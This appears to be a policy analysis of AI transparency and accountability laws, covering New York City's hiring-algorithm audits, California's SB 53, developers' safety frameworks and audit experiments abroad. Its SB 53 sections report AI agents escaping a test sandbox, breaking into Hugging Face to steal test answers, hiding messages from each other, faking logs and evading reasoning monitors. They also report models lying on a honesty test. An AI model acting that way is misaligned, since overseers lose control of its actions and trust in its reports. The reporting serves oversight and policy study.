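Besides relying on complaints, the department reviewed 32 companies whose bias audits had appeared in publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one instance of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

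The 17 problems are only potential violations, because the Comptroller does not decide whether a company has broken the law, and they may involve fewer than 17 companies. But such a large difference suggests that the department was missing violations even when it had the documents. The department had not followed its own written procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise the department lacked.

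Both reviews also started with companies that had published something, so an employer that used a biased tool and posted no audit could not have been among the 32. Companies that had at least tried to comply therefore got the most scrutiny, and posting no audit remained safer.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that it may do so but rarely does. The Comptroller's view seems more accurate, since the department had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints. It is less clear whether the department could make a silent employer explain how it weighs a tool's score.

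### What the city has done since

In its response to the audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

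The department declined to study why it got so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These recommendations were the most likely to reach employers that had posted nothing, since better handling of complaints won't help much if almost nobody complains.

Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), delivered in March, lists the department's recent cases against delivery apps, a storage company, a solar firm and several employment agencies. His May budget testimony describes further cases and an authorized staff of 561, the largest in the department's history. Neither testimony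 mentions Local Law 144. The department may have had investigations it was not ready to announce, but it was eager to publicize its successes and would probably have mentioned a first penalty against an employer for hiding a hiring algorithm.

AI had become a higher priority for the department by the fall. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, noted that the department has a new division for research and data analysis and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Some employers may therefore be checking for the first time whether the law applies to them. If so, the prospect of a more active regulator prompted them to check, after the duty itself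 had failed to for more than three years.

A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in the City Council in May 2026 would create a specialist office within the department to take complaints about AI, run an online portal for them and recommend enforcement. The bill would make it easier to complain, but applicants would still have to discover that an employer had used a tool.

Illinois has placed a more direct duty on employers. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has both prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell applicants about the tool, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Employers satisfy New York City's disclosure law, by contrast, once they have published the figures.

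### Whether hiring has changed

Neither of the two large studies of the law measured whom employers hired. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits over time, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of their 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they could not have shown a change. The reports also gave no version numbers for the tools, so a rise in a ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could mean that the vendor had fixed the software, that different people had applied, or that the auditor had pooled data from different employers. In several cases, the new audit had replaced the old one at the same web address, as has happened with developers' safety frameworks.

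A convincing study would need employers' hiring records from before and after July 2023. National companies could provide a good comparison, because many hire for similar jobs inside and outside the city. But a company that learned its tool was biased would probably replace it everywhere, so the comparison would not show the improvement.

The city has ordered one study of its own. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires the technology department to examine how automated tools affect the hiring and work of city employees. The study does not cover private employers, where most of the uncertainty lies.

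The clearest change is that some employers and vendors paid for bias tests and published the results. Some of those tests might not have happened without the law. A vendor that expects an audit may also fix a problem beforehand, as the law's supporters hoped, but the published audits would not reveal this because they describe only the tool as it was when the auditor tested it.

### Registers of government algorithms

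New York City keeps no central collection of audits under Local Law 144, so anyone looking for them has to search employers' websites one by one. Governments' own algorithms are sometimes easier to look up. Britain and the Netherlands have national registers where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, and New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' tools under a separate law, Local Law 35.

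A register makes disclosures easier to find, but it can have the same gap as the hiring law if organizations decide what to enter. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office said the list published in March 2026 contained a record number of tools. As with incident reports, a higher count could reflect fuller reporting rather than more use.

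A journalist could test how complete the city's list is by requesting agencies' software contracts and comparing them with the list. For Local Law 144, the equivalent records would be vendors' lists of their New York customers. Comparing those with the posted audits would show which employers had rented a hiring tool and posted no audit, and the department could then ask each of them why.

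## AI developers held to their own published safety promises

The biggest frontier developers cannot plausibly claim that SB 53 doesn't apply to them, whereas New York City's employers largely decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them. But the developers write the rules that California can punish them for breaking. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so there is now almost a year of evidence on how developers have used their freedom to write those rules.

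### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The subjects include how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

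The law excuses a false or misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It makes no such exception for breaking the framework, so a developer that wrongly believes it kept its promises could still face a penalty.

Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above 20% on a biological-weapons test until two outside experts have approved its safeguards. Another promises to test its models "where appropriate" and to apply "proportionate" safeguards. Both then release models that score 30% without consulting outside experts. The first company has broken the law, while the second probably hasn't. The first could avoid the problem next time by copying the second's wording, as long as it published the change and a justification.

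The law therefore gives developers reason both to keep their promises and to promise less. Which reason is stronger depends partly on whether anyone else, such as a customer or an employee, would object to a weaker framework.

### Why companies keep two documents

Since December 2025, Anthropic has kept its legal promises in its Frontier Compliance Framework and its voluntary ones in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI made the same separation on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

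OpenAI's voluntary and legal documents define the highest level of cyber risk in almost the same words. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In the voluntary document, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* In the legal document, OpenAI instead says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It may approve a model for further development if its remaining risk is acceptable, which implies some kind of check, but it does not explicitly promise to halt.

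The legal document also leaves OpenAI more room for judgment. The company estimates risks using its tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" ask outside experts for advice.

Legal clarity may explain the separate documents. The Preparedness Framework defines catastrophic risk differently from the laws and, unlike them, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. OpenAI also needed a document that would satisfy both California and Europe. And if every sentence of a research policy could lead to a penalty, a company would probably write a shorter and vaguer policy, much as some officials write blander memos under freedom-of-information laws. Having a separate legal document may have allowed OpenAI to keep its more ambitious voluntary one.

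The less charitable explanation is that companies want to be bound by as little as possible, as Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks such commitments. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's legal framework requires much less than its voluntary policy, because it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, but only because the framework is easy to follow.

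Both explanations may be true, since one concerns the companies' motives and the other the effect. Gallagher's account of the effect is more convincing in OpenAI's case, because the promise to halt development is now in the document that OpenAI has not offered as its legal framework. OpenAI may have been more exposed legally earlier in the year. When critics accused it in February of breaking SB 53, they relied on the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI disputed what the document meant rather than whether the law covered it.

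Still, even a thin legal framework adds something, because before 2026 California could not have fined a developer under SB 53 for breaking any of these promises. SB 53 also covers the voluntary documents in part, since it bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. OpenAI could perhaps break its voluntary policy without a penalty, but it would risk one by claiming to have followed the policy when it knew it hadn't.

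### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the old version, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new version drops that language. It commits Anthropic to a shorter list of safeguards regardless of what its competitors do, and recommends more demanding ones for the whole industry.

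Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability levels meant to trigger new safeguards had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. And some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build alone.

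Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant a pause or very costly safeguards, it was tempting to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that this pressure was enormous, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. SB 53 could create the same temptation wherever a company's framework under the law attaches an expensive duty to a threshold that the company itself measures.

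Despite the timing, Anthropic does not appear to have dropped the pledge to avoid penalties. It had put its legal commitments in a separate document two months earlier, so the pledge was not part of the framework it had offered for enforcement. None of its stated reasons for dropping the pledge concerns SB 53, and it counted the law among the policy's successes. The pledge was also weaker than many people had thought, because a footnote in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

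A more plausible criticism is that the law did nothing to keep the pledge in place. In December, Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Anthropic was open about abandoning this one and discussed it at some length, but little of that openness can be credited to the law, because Anthropic had chosen not to put the pledge in its legal framework.

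The rewrite has not obviously changed how Anthropic treats its current models. Williams and Freund found that it lowered none of the company's existing safeguards. But the new policy, unlike the old one, doesn't imply a pause if a future model becomes dangerous before Anthropic has adequate safeguards. The new policy also requires a public report on overall risk every three to six months. The report covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally, for which SB 53 requires only confidential summaries.

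The old policy is also some evidence that a published promise can change conduct without a law. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers because the policy required stronger protection against chemical and biological weapons. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic activated the protections in May 2025, before SB 53 passed. This is the company's own account of its motives, but the classifiers did change the product itself.

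### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, and that it was activating the associated safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, those safeguards include measures against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those measures, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

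OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had tried to clarify it in the system card. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing long tasks, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

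The Midas Project's last point is persuasive even if OpenAI's interpretation was right. A company that can explain what its promise means after releasing a model has much more freedom than one that must settle the meaning beforehand. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, though it requires courts to interpret the law itself liberally.

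In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This time the allegation concerned the new Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts models into risk tiers from one to three. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it again called the foundation of its approach.

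Whether this broke the law depends on two texts. SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducts under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private, its summaries look incomplete. If it assigned none, it can point to the words "where appropriate and practicable". That defense would be stronger for some risks than for others:

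- **Cyberattacks:** OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition nearly matches the legal framework's Tier 3. It is hard to see why assigning the tier would have been impractical, but a careful reader could also work it out.
- **Loss of control:** The legal framework has three tiers but calls most of them exploratory. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of this risk, so a reader has no other rating to consult.
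- **Harmful manipulation:** The legal framework doesn't define any tiers yet, so OpenAI had none to publish.

The omission matters most for loss of control. The legal framework's Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In a safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitoring, at least when testers told them to try, and that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Readers had some of the relevant evidence but couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached Tier 2.

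A tier would have made Astra easier to compare with other models, but it would not automatically have made Astra safer. According to Fortune's article, each tier triggers particular safeguards, but the framework says only that OpenAI adapts its safeguards to a model's capabilities and deployment. Publishing the missing tiers might have satisfied the Midas Project without requiring OpenAI to change how it protected the model.

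Neither accusation has led to a publicly known penalty or ruling. In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. That is normal for a law-enforcement agency, but it leaves other developers without guidance on what the law requires. They can't tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's interpretation, disagreed without acting, or never examined the question.

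Google's release of an updated reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, on February 12 raised a similar question. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run a new evaluation when an update materially increases performance. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean users had it for seven days before Google published its safety information. The testing may have been good, but outsiders could not check it when the model came out.

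### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

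The break-in apparently injured nobody and fell well short of a catastrophe, so most of the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident did not apply. It is less clear whether the part about deception applied. The evaluation group METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but this was a test of hacking. The definition also requires that the deception materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that it did not. METR's findings came out in late August, after the hearing, so the official may not have known about them. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

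An earlier version of the bill might have covered the break-in more clearly. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. This makes the reporting duty least useful for near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. SB 53 also requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The state may have learned about the break-in from these, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

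Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly in late July. It could hardly have kept the incident secret for long, since another company and the FBI already knew.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, although SB 53 did not require them to. But voluntary disclosure was incomplete. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, access to investigate the July break-in, but limited them to an 18-day period beginning on June 26, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine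 how well OpenAI had responded, so their report could explain much more about the agents' behavior than about the company's.

OpenAI's legal framework may still matter in this case, even though the reporting duty didn't apply. In the framework, OpenAI says that it runs its models in a "sandbox", a closed environment with restricted outward connections, and continuously monitors the environments for its frontier models. A sandbox failure doesn't mean that OpenAI had no sandbox. But in their letter, the attorneys general quote press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If those reports are right, the disconnections would be harder to reconcile with the framework. OpenAI might answer that the framework covers internal models only "in some cases".

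### How the attorneys general responded

The August 3 letter came from the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, but not California. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks. They said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, but they couldn't have used SB 53, which only California's attorney general can enforce.

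California also opened a formal investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of September. The state said in the Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. It sued in mid-November.

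The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI will have the chance to contest these allegations in court.

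The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another law, so SB 53 may still play a part. Even so, the choice of laws suggests that California could have brought much of this case without SB 53, since older laws already prohibited misleading the public. Published safety documents add specific statements that a prosecutor can compare with what the company did.

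A company that expects a prosecutor to check its safety claims might improve its monitoring until the claims are true, or it might stop making claims as specific as "continuously monitored". The lawsuit is too recent to show which response is more common.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. The proposal would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development. These rules would govern what developers do, not only what they disclose.

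OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. Its change of position is understandable, because the break-in showed that a model can harm others before its release, when the law's main public reporting duties do not yet apply. OpenAI could also gain from the change. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI-control company, who argues that expensive monitoring rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but adds that the rules may be necessary anyway.

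The risk to competition depends on which companies the new rules would cover. If the rules kept SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, they would exempt most start-ups but still cover OpenAI's largest rivals. That may be part of why the rules appeal to OpenAI, since a company that slows down alone loses ground. Anthropic made the same argument about slowing down alone when it dropped its pause pledge.

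The request shows how a disclosure law can lead to a stronger one, but it came from an incident that SB 53 had failed to capture. The public learned of the evidence that changed OpenAI's position through Hugging Face's security team and OpenAI's own announcement, not through a report to the state.

### The European code in practice

The EU's Code of Practice, which sets similar duties for its signatories, has already affected what companies write. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to influence an election, even though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk.

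OpenAI also makes some promises only for Europe. If it has reason to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, it promises to reassess the risk and update the model's report as appropriate. For its most capable models, it will consider every six months whether an update is necessary. If it finds that it has failed to follow the code, it will write a plan to correct the problem. SB 53 requires a new report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so it wouldn't necessarily require one after an event like the Hugging Face break-in.

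The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. No fine against a frontier developer seems to have become public by early December. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and a regulator can also get companies to change through private correspondence, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has been inactive.

### What changed, and what would have happened anyway

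Most changes that can be traced to SB 53 are in documents. The clearest changes in conduct came after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also paused some internal work on Astra after finding that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk, and said its stronger security measures had caused costly delays to research.

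| Development | Kind of change | Likely role of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI | Documents | A direct cause, along with the EU code |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge | Documents, with a possible effect on future conduct | No clear role |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in | Disclosure | Not required, according to the state |
| OpenAI's pauses in training and in work on Astra | Conduct | Probably small |

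OpenAI's Astra pause is the best example from 2026 of a developer doing something expensive that its published policy called for. But that policy, the Preparedness Framework, was voluntary, and OpenAI acted a month after its models had attacked another company, when prosecutors, customers and its own staff were watching. In July, before the pause, OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the models in the break-in were already "Critical", a rating that would have required it to halt development under the same policy. Some outside experts thought they were. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed but said the definition was vague enough to leave room for dispute.

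The published frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 worked, because many would have existed without it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies and dates the first to September 2023. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published them as standard practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize what it and many other companies already did.

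Voluntary frameworks did not guarantee good conduct. In August 2025, xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit. If SB 53 had been in force that August, the attorney general could have asked a court whether xAI's framework contained that exception.

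SB 53 would be most likely to make a difference at a developer like xAI, which published its full policy six months after its own deadline. But the best-documented cases of 2026 involve Anthropic and OpenAI, which both adopted frameworks in or soon after 2023. Without SB 53, those two would probably still have published safety policies and system cards, and Hugging Face would still have caught the intruders. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had less reason to write separate legal documents, and the Midas Project would have had to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise rather than the law.

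That difference could matter if companies think the state might act on such an accusation. So far they have little evidence of whether it would. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was actually complying with SB 53. A developer deciding whether to delay a release to keep its promises would have had no public decision under the law from which to predict what would happen if it released anyway.

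## Why exposure often leads to no consequence

By late 2026, the public accusations that OpenAI had broken SB 53 had led to no known penalty. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, had already questioned the common assumption that transparency produces accountability. Fox argued that transparency works through shame, but that "the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure".

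Fox distinguishes clear transparency, which reveals how an institution really behaves, from opaque transparency, which releases information without revealing that behavior. OpenAI's statement that it trained its models on "trillions of tokens" is opaque because it would be true of almost any large developer. An example of clear transparency would be a dated list of the safety tests a company ran on one model, including those the model failed.

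Fox also distinguishes soft accountability, where an institution has to answer questions about its conduct, from hard accountability, where it can also face sanctions. OpenAI's replies to its critics were soft accountability. Sanctions usually depend on clear information about a violation, but that information doesn't guarantee them. After the State Comptroller exposed how weakly New York City enforced its hiring-algorithm law, the city still declined some of the main recommendations.

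### How a $1 million fine shrinks to $9,000

A company that thinks about breaking a promise has to weigh what it would gain against the penalty it can expect. That expected penalty is a product:

expected penalty = chance that someone records the violation × chance that the record comes out × chance that a capable reader notices × chance of a sanction × size of the penalty

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Take a developer that skips a safety test it promised to run. Its internal records are 90% likely to reveal the omission, and there is a 50% chance that the omission can be seen in what the company discloses. Someone who understands the document notices it 20% of the time, and the attorney general then wins the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million in one case out of ten. These figures are invented, but the result shows how quickly a penalty can shrink:

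0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million = $9,000

If skipping the test brings a product to market two weeks earlier, $9,000 won't change the decision.

The same calculation shows where a stronger law would help. The table shows the effect of making each step certain in turn, with the others unchanged.

| Step made certain | Chance before | Expected penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 90% | $10,000 |
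| Disclosure | 50% | $18,000 |
| Reading | 20% | $45,000 |
| Sanction | 10% | $90,000 |

Perfect record-keeping adds only $1,000, because the company already kept good records, while certain punishment adds $81,000. If nobody reads the required disclosures or acts on them, a legislature won't solve the problem by requiring more.

The steps also affect one another. If the state doubled the fine to $2 million and nervous staff then recorded half as many violations, the expected penalty would still be $9,000. A tougher sanction therefore works best when the company can't control the record, as with an automatic log.

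Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would be small for the companies that SB 53 covers. The law's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours. A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The total fine could be higher, since one course of conduct might involve several violations. But the European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for the larger company. With the same chances of detection and punishment, that company's expected penalty would be $5.4 million instead of $9,000.

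### Who pays the auditor

Three large studies from other fields examined what happens when governments check conduct and attach consequences to what they find. The first covers factories in Gujarat, India, where the audit rules were strict on paper. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and plants that failed to submit a report could have their water and electricity cut off.

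But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. Independent engineers repeated the readings and found that 29% of audits had falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed up on them.

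For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers and the regulator began assigning auditors at random and paying them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them were also auditing plants under the old system at the same time, and they were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a more honest set of auditors. A survey about six months after the last audit found that the plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far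 above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, better pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They also paid the auditors from money raised for the study, so a government copying the design would need another source of funding. The main lesson for AI is that certification rules and threats of punishment did little while the auditor's next contract depended on pleasing the plant.

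### Near-certain checks with few prosecutions

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The experiment raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to nearly 100% in a random group of villages, and officials there learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come.

To measure theft, Olken's team dug samples out of the finished roads, surveyed the prices of materials and asked villagers what they had been paid. The team compared its estimate of the true cost with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24% of the money was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points.

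That drop is substantial but modest for a 25-fold increase in the chance of a check. Almost 20% of spending was still unaccounted for in villages that knew auditors were coming. The later steps in the chain were weak because auditors mostly found procedural faults that couldn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one form of corruption with another.

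Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. In some villages, the team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending did not fall measurably. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but had no effect on missing materials. Materials made up about three-quarters of the budget, and each villager could leave the checking to someone else. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise direct them to their supporters.

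Catastrophic AI risk is more like the missing gravel than the missing wages, because almost everyone would benefit if someone checked a developer's biological-weapons tests, but hardly anyone has enough at stake personally to do it. Publishing a safety framework lets the public read it but doesn't give anyone the job of checking the developer's work.

### The threat of legal action

Brazil's audits came with a more credible threat of prosecution. Since 2003, the federal comptroller's office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to examine how they spent federal money. It publishes the findings online and sends them to bodies that can take action against the officials responsible.

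Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities being audited for the first time with municipalities that had been audited before. A lottery had chosen both groups, so the earlier audit probably caused any systematic difference between them. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and a past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. In places with local media, each additional audit of a neighboring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%, apparently because mayors learned from it that the risk was real.

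The researchers built a model of mayors' choices to work out why corruption fell. Voters might have removed corrupt mayors, or mayors might have feared losing the next election or facing other consequences, chiefly prosecution. In the model, legal penalties, a category that can also include some damage to reputation, accounted for 72% of the reduction. The model predicted that increasing these penalties by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%, while increasing the chance of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. These predictions depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8% reduction, which comes directly from the lottery.

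In the model, telling every municipality about its neighbors' audits had only a modest effect, because the news would raise some mayors' estimates of the risk and lower others'. Some AI developers may likewise conclude from the lack of known penalties under SB 53 that the risk is lower than they had feared.

The audits also reduced corruption but not ordinary mismanagement. By analogy, the threat of a penalty could stop a developer from knowingly skipping a test, but it would do less to help a careful developer notice an insecure test environment.

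Audits probably also change behavior more when their timing is unpredictable. Avis and colleagues cite research from Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption at first, but the effect faded in later rounds. Brazilian mayors could not predict when auditors would come because audits were assigned by lottery. A developer that knows the date of its yearly audit can prepare for it, as American counties did for the days when pollution monitors were running.

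### What happens when checking lapses

Food labels in the United States do well on the early steps of the chain, since almost every package has one in a standard format that shoppers can read before they buy. Enforcement is the weak step because federal agencies stopped checking labels by random sampling.

Shen and colleagues trace part of the problem to divided responsibility. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture differ in how they review labels and define some claims, while the Federal Trade Commission handles deceptive advertising. Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a misleading label. POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, sued Coca-Cola over its use of pomegranate in marketing a drink. At around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims. Competitors can be a useful check, but they look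 for lies that cost them sales and have little reason to expose practices they share.

Enforcers may also concentrate on violations that are easy to prove. California's privacy agency has brought cases against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for failing to register and pay a fee. Proving that a company failed to register takes little evidence, whereas proving that a description of training data is false could take experts and access to the data. Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosures can draw resources away from pursuing worse conduct.

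### Who can check an AI developer

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. Bommasani and colleagues proposed this approach in 2025, before the law passed.

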